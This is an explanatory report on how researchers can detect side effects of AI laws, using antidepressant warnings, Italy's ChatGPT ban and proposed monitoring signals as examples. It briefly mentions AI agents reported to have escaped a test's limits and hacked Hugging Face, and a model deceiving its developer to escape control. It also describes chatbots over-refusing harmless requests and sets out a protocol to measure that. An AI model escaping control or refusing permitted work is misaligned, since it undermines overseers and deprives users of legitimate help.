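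State laws on particular uses of AI are more likely to cause trouble. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that state AI rules keep companies from developing some products and that this loss is hidden. It cites a Colorado law that required developers and deployers to identify and reduce possible harms. The state's governor and dozens of small businesses worried that the law would deter the industry. Their worries are a reason to look for an effect, but they don't show that any company closed or gave up a product.

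### Is there a measurable effect in Europe?

In October 2023 the US State Department warned in a leaked analysis that the AI Act might favour established companies that could afford to comply, according to Akin's *EU AI Act Could Limit Competition*. There is little evidence on whether this is happening, partly because the high-risk duties don't begin until December 2027. Any effect so far must come mainly from other duties or from companies preparing for the high-risk ones.

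*Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access* (Graham and Nur Akcan, 2026) looked for an effect on AI in healthcare by comparing device approvals, new patents and venture capital before and after the Act was announced, using six years of data. It found no sustained, statistically significant change except in data from the OECD, where the averages for EU and non-EU countries differed. This is modest evidence against the prediction that the Act would quickly drive away investment. It is weaker evidence about other industries, because medical devices already had to meet strict safety rules, so the Act adds less to their costs.

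The available figures on product launches come from company surveys. TechRound reports that in a February 2026 survey by ACT, 58 percent of developers in the EU and the UK said regulation had caused delays. Legal uncertainty cost companies an average of between €94,000 and €322,000 a year each. The FII Institute cites a survey with similar results, in which a third of developers had also removed features to comply.

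These surveys show that many developers blame regulation for delays, but not how much the AI Act contributed. The EU has several other digital laws, and the Act does not apply to products that British developers sell only at home. Developers may also blame the law for a product that would have been late anyway. Comparing the same product's release dates in different countries would be a better measure, although a late European release could still be due to the GDPR or translation.

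It is hard to measure a regulation's effect on investment by comparing Europe with America. A graphic in NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025) shows that between 2014 and 2020, US investors' monthly deals with American ventures rose from 200 to about 350, while their deals with European ventures fell from around 80 to 50. The GDPR may have caused some of this difference, but so could an American boom unrelated to European law. This problem is likely to be worse for the EU's AI Act, because American developers attracted enormous investment after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and European investment would have fallen behind even without the Act.

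### Would fewer developers be safer?

If compliance costs did reduce the number of AI companies, safety could improve or worsen. Fewer companies are easier to supervise, because a regulator with 50 inspectors can assign ten to each of five developers but only one to each of 50. Large developers can also afford specialised safety staff, and those with few competitors may feel less pressure to release a model before testing it properly.

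But the remaining companies would have more power, and a flaw in one model would affect more people. A regulator would also find it harder to take a dangerous model off the market if hospitals and banks had no alternative to it. Regulatory capture would become easier too, because each company would have more to gain from lobbying. In the lobbying example above, three companies would each gain $100 million from a weaker rule. If 300 companies shared that $300 million, each would get only $1 million and might leave the lobbying to the others. AI regulators are especially exposed to this influence because they depend on developers for much of their information.

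The GDPR gives some reason to doubt that concentration makes supervision easier. Google was the dominant supplier to websites, so regulators knew where to look. Yet the French regulator did not fine it for its use of cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise visitors, until December 2020, two and a half years after the law took effect. Having few companies to supervise is little help to a regulator that lacks the resources to investigate them, and in a survey that Johnson and colleagues cite, 21 of 30 national data-protection authorities said they did not have enough staff, money or technical resources.

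Concentrated power is most dangerous among developers of the most powerful models, but compliance costs probably add little to that danger because the cost of training already keeps most companies out. Compliance costs are more likely to drive out companies that build specialised products, such as hiring or medical software. Whether this makes people less safe depends on which companies leave. If careless companies leave, the rule is working as intended. If a careful company leaves because it can't afford the paperwork, its customers may end up with a worse product from a larger supplier.

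## How to tell a side effect from a coincidence

When the number of apps in Google's store fell in 2018, possible causes included the GDPR and Google's own removal of outdated apps. Any change that follows a rule could similarly have another cause. Researchers have two standard ways to check: they can compare the people a rule covers with their own earlier trend, or with people it doesn't cover.

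### Extending the old trend

The first method, an interrupted time series, needs many measurements from before the rule and many from after it. Researchers fit a line to the earlier ones, extend it past the start of the rule and check whether the later measurements depart from it. In its simplest form the equation is:

Y = a + b·t + c·D + d·D·(t − T) + error

Y is the thing measured, and t is the period number. The rule starts in period T, and D is 0 before T and 1 from T on. The old trend is a + b·t, c is the jump when the rule starts, and d is the change in slope.

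Suppose accidents in an industry follow the trend 50 + 2t, where t counts quarters, and a safety rule starts in quarter 11. Accidents drop at once by 10 (c = −10), then rise by 3 a quarter instead of 2 (d = 1). In quarter 15 there are 50 + 30 − 10 + 4 = 74 accidents, against 80 on the old trend. By quarter 21 the reduction has disappeared. Someone who looked only at the first year would call the rule a success, while someone who compared quarter 15 with quarter 10 (70 accidents) would call it a failure.

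The method assumes that the old trend would have continued without the rule, so it can't be used to separate the rule's effects from those of anything else that happened at the same time.

### Warnings about antidepressants

In 2003 and 2004 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned that antidepressants might make children and adolescents more likely to think about or attempt suicide. In October 2004 it ordered a boxed warning on the labels. In the trials it relied on, young patients who took an antidepressant had almost twice the risk of those who took a placebo, though most cases involved suicidal thoughts rather than attempts, and nobody died by suicide.

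The FDA wanted doctors to monitor young patients more closely. Critics feared this would backfire because doctors and parents would avoid the drugs instead, and untreated depression would lead to more suicide attempts.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior*, tested this with the records of 11 health plans from 2000 to 2010. They had 15 quarters from before the warnings and 24 from after them, and left out the five quarters in between, when the FDA issued its advisories and newspapers reported them. They had no reliable record of suicide attempts, so they counted hospital and emergency treatment for poisoning by psychotropic drugs, which act on the mind. The table compares the end of 2006 with the extended trend:

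| Age | Antidepressant use | Users per 100,000 people | Poisonings | Poisonings per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–17 | −31.0% | −696 | +21.7% | +2 |
| 18–29 | −24.3% | −1,216 | +33.7% | +4 |
| 30–64 | −14.5% | −1,621 | +5.2% (not significant) | +0.5 |

The increases among the two younger groups amount to about 77 additional poisonings in 2.5 million people. The number of suicides did not change in any age group.

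The 31 percent fall is smaller than it sounds. About 1.6 percent of adolescents received an antidepressant in that quarter, compared with about 2.2 percent if the earlier rising trend had continued. Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry (2020), in *Duty to Warn*, object that use among the young levelled off rather than plummeted. Both descriptions can be correct, because the 31 percent figure compares use with the extended trend, while theirs compares it with earlier use.

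Lu and colleagues included adults over 30 as a comparison group because the warnings were not about them. But these adults cut their use too, so they can't be used to estimate what would have happened without the warnings. They can still be used to test whether losing treatment caused the additional poisonings. If it did, groups that lost more treatment should have had larger increases in poisonings. Adults over 30 lost the most treatment per 100,000 people and had no significant increase. Among girls aged 10 to 17, use fell by 892 per 100,000 and poisonings hardly changed, while among boys it fell by only 507 and poisonings doubled. Young adults fit the theory better, since women lost more treatment than men and had a larger increase in poisonings. On the whole, these comparisons count against the theory, though not decisively, because going without treatment may be more dangerous for some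 groups than for others.

### Were the poisonings suicide attempts?

Seven critical letters followed, according to The BMJ's *Antidepressants, FDA warnings, and suicide under the microscope . . . again* (2014), and several attacked the use of poisonings as a proxy for suicide attempts. Lu and colleagues had cited a validation study in which 79.7 percent of such poisonings were suicide attempts. Spielmans and colleagues point out that this figure came from British Columbia. The study's figure for the United States, where all of Lu and colleagues' patients lived, was 67.2 percent. Two of the critics had worked on the validation study.

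At the American rate, 67 of every 100 adolescent poisonings before the warnings were suicide attempts and 33 were something else, such as accidents or drug misuse. An increase of 22 could consist entirely of these other cases if they grew by two-thirds. At the Canadian rate, there were only 20 other cases, so they would have had to more than double. Mark Olfson of Columbia University, quoted in Psychiatry Online (2014), suggested that growing drug misuse might explain the increase, since accidental poisonings with stimulants had recently risen a great deal.

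Two other objections are weaker. The proxy misses about 60 percent of suicide attempts, but if it misses the same share every year, the percentage change is still right. Spielmans and colleagues also find it illogical that fewer prescriptions would lead to more overdoses. But most psychotropic poisonings involve tranquillisers, which a person can take without an antidepressant prescription.

Lu and colleagues chose their measure because hospitals recorded deliberate self-harm incompletely, and how completely varied between places and years. They didn't use a more accurate method because it relied partly on diagnoses of depression, which doctors made less often after the warnings, so it could have shown a fall in attempts when there was none. When they repeated the analysis with poisonings by any drug, the increase among adolescents shrank to 13.9 percent, and they found no change among young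 adults, the group with the largest increase on the original measure.

Other data don't support a large increase either. The critics listed five sources that showed no rise in suicide attempts or deaths at the time. An influential 2007 study had predicted 44 more suicides among American children under 15 in 2005 than in 2003, an increase of 18 percent. According to Spielmans and colleagues, the 2005 figures showed no substantial increase.

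### Eleven studies of the same event

Ten years later, *Intended and unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings* (Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the 11 studies, out of 34 found, that met its standards for research design. Several of these found large reductions in mental health care after the warnings, followed by marked increases in psychotropic poisonings and suicide deaths. According to The Hospitalist, doctor visits for depression fell by 20 to 40 percent and antidepressant use by 20 to 50 percent. Only one study had measured whether doctors monitored patients more closely, which was the purpose of the warnings, and it found no increase.

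Stephen Soumerai said in a statement quoted by Patient Care (2024) that the consistency of the harms "indicate this is not a coincidence", and recommended that the FDA downgrade or remove the boxed warnings. Consistency is a good argument against measurement error, because 11 research teams are unlikely to make the same mistake, but a poor one against coincidence, because anything else that harmed young Americans in about 2004 would show up in every study of that group and period. The review also uses poisonings as a proxy for suicide attempts, and three of its ten authors had worked on the 2014 paper.

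Countries that issued warnings at different times or with different wording would provide more independent evidence. *A 10-Year Analysis of the Effects of Media Coverage of Regulatory Warnings* followed the use of SSRIs, the most common type of antidepressant, in the Netherlands and Britain from 2000 to 2010. When newspapers covered the warnings heavily, use changed, especially among young people, but the changes were temporary and total use doubled over the decade. A study that stopped a year after the warnings would have missed the recovery.

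The warnings very probably reduced treatment, since use fell abruptly in every age group and many studies found the same. It is still unsettled whether they also caused suicide attempts. Spielmans and colleagues still think the warnings were justified, because the trials that prompted them are better evidence than any time series.

### Subtracting the change in a comparison group

The second method, difference-in-differences, replaces the extended trend with a comparison group:

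effect = (covered group after − covered group before) − (comparison group after − comparison group before)

In the day-care experiment in Haifa, late arrivals rose from 8.0 to 16.4 a week in centres that introduced a fine and fell from 10.0 to 9.2 in centres that didn't. The effect of the fine is the difference between these two changes, (16.4 − 8.0) − (9.2 − 10.0) = 8.4 + 0.8 = 9.2 additional late arrivals a week. Comparing only the two later figures would have given 7.2, because the centres with the fine started with fewer late arrivals.

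The two groups can start at different levels, but they would have to have changed by the same amount without the rule. In Haifa, the researchers picked the centres at random, which makes this plausible. Governments rarely choose at random whom to regulate, so researchers usually check whether the two groups followed similar trends before the rule. Similar trends are reassuring, but they don't prove that the groups would have stayed on them.

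### Two papers on Italy's ChatGPT ban

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT because it saw no legal basis for the mass collection of personal data to train it. The ban came without warning and lasted about four weeks. Two economists in Australia used the ban to study what happens to programmers who lose an AI tool. Their data came from GitHub, a website where programmers store and collaborate on code, which records the time of every public action.

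Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, reported within three weeks that the output of Italian developers had fallen by around 50 percent in the first two business days and then recovered. A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, replaced that paper with one that reached a very different conclusion:

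| | 2023 paper | 2024 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Over 8,000 | 36,358 |
| Comparison countries | Austria and France | Austria, France and Spain |
| Time after the ban | Two working days, then the next three | Four working days |
| Main measure | Did the user release a usable version of a program that day? | Did the user do any productive work that day, and did project owners accept it? |
| How it divides users | By whether they list an employer or other organisation | By whether they joined GitHub before 2017 |
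| Main result | Half as many releases among users with an organisation | More and better work by newer users; fewer problems resolved by experienced ones |

The famous 50 percent was a drop in the share of users with an organisation who released something on a given day. That share averaged about 2.4 percent, and the ban lowered it by 1.2 percentage points. Kreitmeir and Raschky tested four measures of output in two groups of users over those two days, and only this one of the eight results was statistically significant. Total activity, for example, did not change significantly in either group.

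In the 2024 paper, newer users were about 2 percentage points more likely to do productive work on a given day, compared with an average of 23 percent. Project owners also accepted more of their suggested changes. Experienced users did about as much work overall as before, but their chance of resolving a reported problem on a given day fell by 0.8 percentage points from an average of 2.0 percent.

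The two papers don't quite contradict each other, because users could have released fewer programs while working on more days. The drop in releases also came mainly from people with older accounts, which fits the later finding that experienced users lost something. But the 2024 paper counts releases only as part of a wider total, so readers can't tell whether the original result would hold with four times as many users.

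Kreitmeir and Raschky adjusted the new results for the number of tests they had run, since testing many things makes a chance finding more likely. The increase in accepted changes remained clearly significant, the increase in newer users' output became borderline, and the loss for experienced users was no longer significant even at the 10 percent level. They also repeated the analysis as if the ban had started a week earlier. A reliable method should then show no effect, and theirs mostly showed none. But the measure of accepted changes fell by about 0.6 points among newer users in that week, half as much as it rose after the real ban, so some of the real increase may be ordinary fluctuation.

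The result also depends on the choice of equation. The main results allow for different trends among Italian users and the others before the ban, and show no significant effect on total output. Without that allowance, Italian users as a whole produced significantly more after the ban. The data cover only four days before the ban, which is a short period for estimating a trend.

Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that newer programmers did better without ChatGPT because they had been failing to notice its mistakes and losing time to them, though ChatGPT may just have distracted them. The result applies to the ChatGPT of early 2023, which was much worse at programming than current models. Italian users could also still access other AI tools, including GitHub's Copilot.

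### Building an artificial Italy

Both papers also asked whether Italians got around the ban, and here the results stayed the same. Synthetic control, which produced the artificial Louisiana in the study of age checks, can produce an artificial Italy too. With invented figures for interest in VPNs:

| | Two weeks before | One week before | After the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 10 | 15 | 14 |
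| Country B | 30 | 31 | 32 |
| Artificial Italy (half A, half B) | 20 | 23 | 23 |
| Italy | 20 | 23 | 60 |

Neither country resembles Italy on its own, but the average of the two matches it exactly in both weeks before the ban. The estimated effect is 60 − 23 = 37. In practice, a computer finds the weights. Researchers should have data from many more periods before the rule, because a combination can easily fit just two by luck.

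Kreitmeir and Raschky used a more general version of this method with daily data from 25 EU countries. On the first working day of the ban, Italian searches about VPNs were 52 points higher than expected on a 100-point scale. They averaged about 21 points higher over the whole week.

Searches for VPNs don't show that people used them, so Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked at Tor, a network that hides where its users are. The number of Italians using its hidden entry points, which are harder to block, rose by about 9 percent, while use of the ordinary ones hardly changed. People who wanted to avoid a block had reason to prefer the hidden ones, which makes a coincidence less likely. In 2023 Kreitmeir and Raschky thought that programmers' output fell because they spent time on such workarounds. The larger study then found no general loss, which left little for that explanation to account for,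 but the evidence that people evaded the ban doesn't depend on it.

### Why AI laws are harder to test

The Italian ban was sudden, limited to one country and aimed at a product with millions of users, whereas most AI laws take effect gradually and are aimed at a few companies.

The small number of AI developers limits what any method can show. Suppose a law covers three of six developers, and afterwards those three have the three worst safety scores. There are 20 ways to pick three developers out of six, so this would happen by chance 5 percent of the time even if the law had no effect. No ranking of six developers could provide stronger evidence. Researchers could count models instead of companies, but models from the same company share staff and policies, so ten of them provide much less evidence than ten independent cases.

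A comparison group is also hard to find when companies respond to a law everywhere. Because Anthropic watermarks Claude's text worldwide, there is no unmarked Claude text in Brazil to compare with marked text in France. A partial response elsewhere is more misleading because the comparison still produces an estimate, but one that is too small. If a law makes developers cut a certain kind of testing by 10 percent where it applies and by 6 percent elsewhere, difference-in-differences gives an effect of 4 percentage points instead of 10. Using the adults who stopped taking antidepressants as a comparison group creates the same problem.

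AI changes so quickly that extending a straight-line trend is a poor way to estimate what would have happened without a law. Suppose reported AI incidents grow by 40 percent every quarter, from 10 to 14, 20 and 27, and then a law that has no effect at all comes into force. A straight line through the first four quarters predicts 32 and 38 incidents in the next two, but the actual figures are 38 and 54. The law therefore appears to have caused 6 additional incidents in the first quarter and 16 in the second, which looks like both a jump and a steeper slope. Fitting the line to the logarithms of the figures would solve the problem here, but only because the growth rate is constant; when the rate changes, nobody knows which curve to extend.

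Companies also prepare for laws before the laws take effect. If a developer rewrites its safety documents six months early, a baseline from those six months already includes the change, and the law will seem to have done nothing. Lu and colleagues dealt with this by excluding 15 months of data. Doing the same for the EU's high-risk rules would mean excluding everything from the Act's adoption in 2024 to December 2027, and the AI systems before and after that gap would have little in common.

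It is also hard to trace a side effect to one law when several take effect at about the same time. New York's and Illinois's laws both take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's high-risk rules follow in December 2027, a month before Illinois's audit duty. If large developers change their testing that winter, the date alone won't show which law was responsible. Researchers can look for effects that only one of the laws should have. A change in how developers prepare for independent auditors would point to Illinois's law, and a change confined to hiring software would point to the EU's.

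Some rules are easier to study than others. Researchers can detect bunching at a compute threshold by comparing models on either side of it, without needing a trend or a second country for comparison. When a rule reaches some companies later than others, the later ones can serve as a comparison group as long as they don't react early. Emergency orders like Italy's leave nobody time to prepare, so companies' behavior beforehand isn't a reaction to the order.

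### Naming the side effect first

A researcher who tracks many indicators will find "effects" of a law that has none. At the usual 5 percent level, each test of a law without effects has a 1 in 20 chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm among n of them is:

1 − 0.95ⁿ

For 20 indicators this is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64, so the researcher will probably find something to report. The last column below shows the stricter level each test would have to meet to keep the total chance at about 5 percent, which is simply 5 percent divided by the number of tests:

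| Indicators tested | Chance of at least one false alarm | Level needed for each test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 14% | 1.7% |
| 8 | 34% | 0.6% |
| 20 | 64% | 0.25% |

The eight results behind the 50 percent figure for Italy fall in the third row. Their true chance of a false alarm was probably a little below 34 percent because the measures overlapped. A user who does more of one kind of work often does more of another. Kreitmeir and Raschky called releases their preferred measure, which counts in their favour, but a reader can't tell whether they preferred it before seeing the results.

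If every test uses a stricter significance level, small but real effects will fail. With few developers to study, almost nothing would pass at 0.25 percent. It is better to name one or two suspected side effects before the law starts and test those at close to the ordinary level. The researchers who studied age checks on pornography websites registered their predictions in this way.

A useful prediction leaves little room to decide afterwards what counts as confirmation. Almost any result could be taken to confirm "The Illinois audit duty will harm safety research." A more useful prediction would be "In 2028, developers with over $500 million in revenue will publish at least a fifth fewer kinds of safety test than in 2026, and smaller frontier developers will not", which specifies the measure, direction, size, dates and comparison group. If it turned out to be wrong, the critics who made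 it would have to accept that as evidence in the law's favour.

Researchers should still look through the other 18 or 19 indicators, because there may be side effects nobody predicted. Anything they find there is a suspicion to test on new data. The gains for newer programmers in Italy are a good candidate. The next time a government or a company suddenly withdraws a coding tool, someone could test only whether newer programmers gain.

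## What to measure, and who holds the data

Researchers can check a prediction that developers will publish 20% fewer kinds of safety test in 2028 than in 2026 only if someone counted the kinds published in 2026. They also have to prepare early for each of the other side effects by choosing a signal, finding out who has the data, collecting a baseline and listing possible explanations other than regulation before they see the results.

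### A signal for each mechanism

| Side effect | Signal | Data source | Baseline | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers leave safety work to deployers | Developers' models do worse on safety tests before deployers add anything, and developers spend less on safety | Repeated tests of the unmodified models; developers' accounts and contracts | Tests of versions from before anyone proposed the rule | All developers are rushing, or they have found cheaper methods |
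| Developers design to a threshold or a test | Models cluster just below a compute threshold, or do much worse on newly written test questions | Declared training computation, checked against hardware records; new tests | Models from before the law | Developers round their figures or put more computation into inference |
| Activity moves outside the rule | Customers move to models that the rule doesn't cover and that have weaker safeguards | Weekly usage of each model; panels of users | Several months of weekly figures | The other models became cheaper or better |
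| Companies do more than the rule asks | Models refuse more harmless requests | The same requests, sent every week | Refusals in the months before the rule | A new model version, or a new kind of attack |
| People stop looking for danger | Outside researchers publish fewer safety studies, and companies report fewer kinds of test | Publications; company reports; surveys of researchers | Counts from several earlier years, also for a field that the rule doesn't affect | Funding moved, or researchers took jobs at AI companies |
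| Costs favour large companies | Fewer new firms sell the product, and the largest firms gain market share | Company registers; investment and sales records | New firms per quarter over several years | Investors lost interest in the whole industry |

Most of these signals can reveal a change but not whether it did any harm.

Counts of published safety frameworks and completed audits are easy to collect but are poor measures of safety. As Paz argues, companies can learn to satisfy formal requirements while the underlying harm continues, so these counts can rise even if no one is safer.

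### Refused requests, from baseline to inquiry

Over-compliance by chatbots is probably the easiest of the six to measure, because anyone with an account can send harmless requests and count the refusals. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new law will fine developers whose models help with cyberattacks. A university wants to know whether developers respond by blocking legitimate work:

1. Six months before the law starts, security specialists write 2,000 harmless requests that look a little like harmful ones, such as a request to repair a flaw in one's own website. They keep the requests secret so that developers can't adjust their filters to them.
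2. Every week the university sends all 2,000 to each leading model, including some that the law doesn't cover. It also counts a request as refused if the system passes it to a weaker model, as Anthropic's filter for Fable 5 does.
3. Over the six months, both groups of models refuse 2 percent on average, or 40 requests. This is the baseline.
4. The university announces in advance what will trigger an inquiry: refusals by the covered models must rise by at least 2 percentage points more than refusals by the others, four weeks in a row.
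5. After the law starts, refusals rise from 2 to 5 percent among the covered models and from 2 to 2.5 percent among the others. The difference is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 points. When it has lasted four weeks, the inquiry begins.

With 2,000 requests, chance is unlikely to explain even a one-point rise in refusals. A model that still refused 2 percent on average would refuse between 28 and 52 requests about 95 percent of the time, and a one-point rise would bring the total to 60. The university chose a threshold of 2 points because it thought a smaller rise would harm users too little to justify an inquiry. A much smaller test would cause false alarms. With 100 new requests, the same model would refuse four or more about one time in seven, and its refusal rate would appear to have at least doubled.

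The investigators would then ask developers what they had changed and why. If criminals had just published a new way around the safeguards, stricter filters might have been sensible even without the law. The investigators would also need to know how many harmful requests the filters stop. If they stop many more than before, the law may be working as intended, despite the drawbacks for users. If harmful requests get through as often as before, users face those drawbacks with no gain in safety.

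The test can't measure how often ordinary users are refused, because its requests are more borderline than theirs. Only the developer's records can show that. But the test is cheap. At 2 cents a request, running it weekly on ten models would cost about $21,000 a year.

### What the existing sources can show

Several sources already collect information on AI failures and AI use, though nobody designed them to detect side effects:

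| Source | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Serious-incident reports under the EU AI Act | Grave failures that a company knows about, including some that never reach the press | Minor failures, or anything from before the duty began |
| Post-market monitoring under the same Act | How people use an AI product after its release, and how it behaves | Much to outsiders, because companies keep most of the results |
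| Incident reports under the US state laws | The worst failures of frontier models | Everyday harm, such as a biased hiring decision |
| AI Incident Database | Details of individual cases, including many from before these laws | How often such cases happen |
| The OECD's AI incident monitor | Trends in news coverage in many countries | Whether incidents increased or only the coverage did |
| Public usage statistics | Movement of customers between models | Why customers moved |
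| Company transparency reports | What a company promises, and how its promises change | What the company left out |

Post-market monitoring could be the most useful of these. According to Uuk, the EU's AI Office told signatories of its code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2026 that they could include an analysis of how people use their models. Such an analysis could show that customers had abandoned a feature after a rule took effect, or that a filter was blocking nurses' questions about drug doses. Monitoring of high-risk systems, such as hiring software, becomes compulsory in December 2027 at the earliest.

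Very few events count as incidents under the state laws. Three of the four kinds of incident in California's law involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape control, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. If nobody was hurt, a developer could argue that such an incident falls outside most of California's definition. Britain has no comparable law. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the AI minister, the House of Commons committee chair Chi Onwurah asked what reporting requirements applied and whether they were adequate.

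Compulsory reports also begin only when the law takes effect, so they provide no baseline from before it. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor cover earlier years and can partly fill the gap. Members of the public submit cases to the database, and editors check them and group reports of the same event. The OECD's monitor uses software to find and sort news articles. Both depend heavily on journalists, who may write more about AI failures once a new law has made the subject political.

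Company reports are easy to compare over time, though reading them takes patience. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on large online platforms, requires yearly risk assessments and outside audits. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, call these documents legalistic, long and often hard to understand. Their outlet, Tech Policy Press, built a public library of them that an AI assistant can search, with page references to the originals. A similar library of AI safety frameworks would make it much easier to check whether companies' promises become vaguer after a law passes.

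### Why reports can rise while danger falls

The number of reported incidents depends on three things:

reported incidents = hours of use × incidents per hour × share of incidents reported

Suppose a law makes a product safer and also makes companies report more of its failures, while the product becomes more popular:

| | Year before the law | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of use | 100 million | 180 million |
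| Incidents per million hours | 2 | 1.25 |
| Actual incidents | 200 | 225 |
| Share reported | 20% | 40% |
| Reported incidents | 40 | 90 |

Reported incidents more than doubled, although each hour of use became almost 40 percent less dangerous. Someone who saw only the reports might conclude that the law had backfired.

Deaths are harder to overlook than wrong answers, so severe incidents can help show whether a rise in reports comes from more failures or better reporting. If reports of minor failures triple while deaths per hour stay the same, better reporting is a likely explanation. This check is weak when deaths are very rare, as they probably will be for frontier models.

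Two separate lists of incidents allow a better estimate. Suppose a regulator has 60 reports and a database built from news articles has 40 incidents, 20 of which are also on the regulator's list. The regulator therefore knows about half of the incidents in the news. If it also knows about half of all the others, the true total is:

60 × 40 / 20 = 120

If the regulator's share rose from half to three-quarters the next year, its count would go from 60 to 90 even if the number of incidents stayed the same. The estimate assumes that news coverage doesn't make an incident more likely to reach the regulator. It probably does, because a company can hardly hide a failure that has already been reported. That would inflate the overlap between the news reports and the regulator's records, making the estimated total too low.

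Hours of use are a sensible denominator for a chatbot but a poor one for an AI agent that works all night without supervision. Tasks or actions would be a better measure for agents, and the number of applicants scored would be better for hiring software. Few published figures measure any of these. OpenAI reports that 159.1 million people in the EU use ChatGPT's search function. But Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that this is only part of its user base there, and it doesn't measure how long anyone spends on it. Companies could probably publish rounded totals of hours or tasks without giving away much to competitors.

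### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Developers hold the best data on most of these signals, and they may gain or lose from what it shows. Without misstating any figure, a developer that dislikes a law can publish the rise in refused harmless requests and leave out a fall in successful attacks, and one that wants credit for its safety work can do the opposite.

An outsider with access to the company can reduce this problem. The best recent example is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. A study of a law's effects would need similar access. METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, equivalent to about two and a half people working full time. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test results,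 training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

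Readers can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential details from helping other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second opinion would be most useful there.

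Anthropic's reason is plausible. A detailed account of how to speed up AI research could help competitors do the same, and people who worry about the pace of AI have reason to object to that. But the redactions also protect the company's commercial position, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed.

The dispute has reached the British Parliament. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, a letter of 4 December, White (2026) declined on Anthropic's behalf to give a House of Commons committee the unredacted report. White called the missing information highly commercially sensitive, but accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day in a letter with the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne argued that a reason not to publish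 something isn't a reason to keep it from a committee that can read it in private. That seems right in principle, although each additional reader makes a leak slightly more likely, and a committee may lack the expertise to judge the evidence.

METR's access also let it compare the public and private versions of an Anthropic risk report. In the public version, from August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure was plausibly higher. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was consistent with that figure, but most readers would probably have imagined a smaller number.

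The difference mattered because the company used such estimates to judge whether it had reached an early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold.

A company that grants access voluntarily can refuse it next time. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. The UK AI Security Institute did test an early version of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2. One missed model may not matter much for a single safety check, but it matters a great deal for a baseline, because researchers need the same measurement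 from every model and the missing ones may differ from the rest.

### A legal right to data

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives some researchers a legal right to data from platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. Researchers previously depended on whatever data the companies chose to offer, which limited what they could study, according to *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) by Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator. The regulator handles most applications for access because most of the large platforms have their European headquarters in Ireland.

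Researchers who want publicly accessible data, such as public posts in bulk, apply to the company. Those who want non-public data need a regulator's approval. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists the conditions. An applicant must:

- belong to a research organisation and be independent of commercial interests;
- disclose who funds the work;
- protect the data adequately;
- show that the work needs the data and will help people understand systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them;
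- publish the results free of charge.

The route to non-public data opened in October 2025 and has been very slow. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe how their own request failed. The Irish regulator published its guidance in February 2026, and the law firm Matheson later reported that the regulator had not yet used its power to request data for a researcher. In May 2026, the European Commission and national regulators were still meeting the platforms to prepare for the first requests (*Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026).

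It isn't clear whether anyone had obtained access to non-public data by September. Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS said in a conference talk that regulators had not approved a single application for it, according to notes by Bruns (2026) in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*. Twelve days earlier, Vermeulen and Lemoine had written that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch was already using such access to study Google's AI summaries. Even if they are correct, this right of access has led to hardly any research in its first year.

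Public data have been easier to get, though access depends on the company. X rejects about three-quarters of applications, while TikTok approves about three-quarters, according to Snurblog. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to improve access and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026).

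The law never defines "data", which is part of the trouble. Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that platforms use this gap to offer only anonymous totals and ready-made datasets. Researchers also have to guess what data a company holds before they can ask for it. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data, but according to Bruns's notes, these have been superficial so far.

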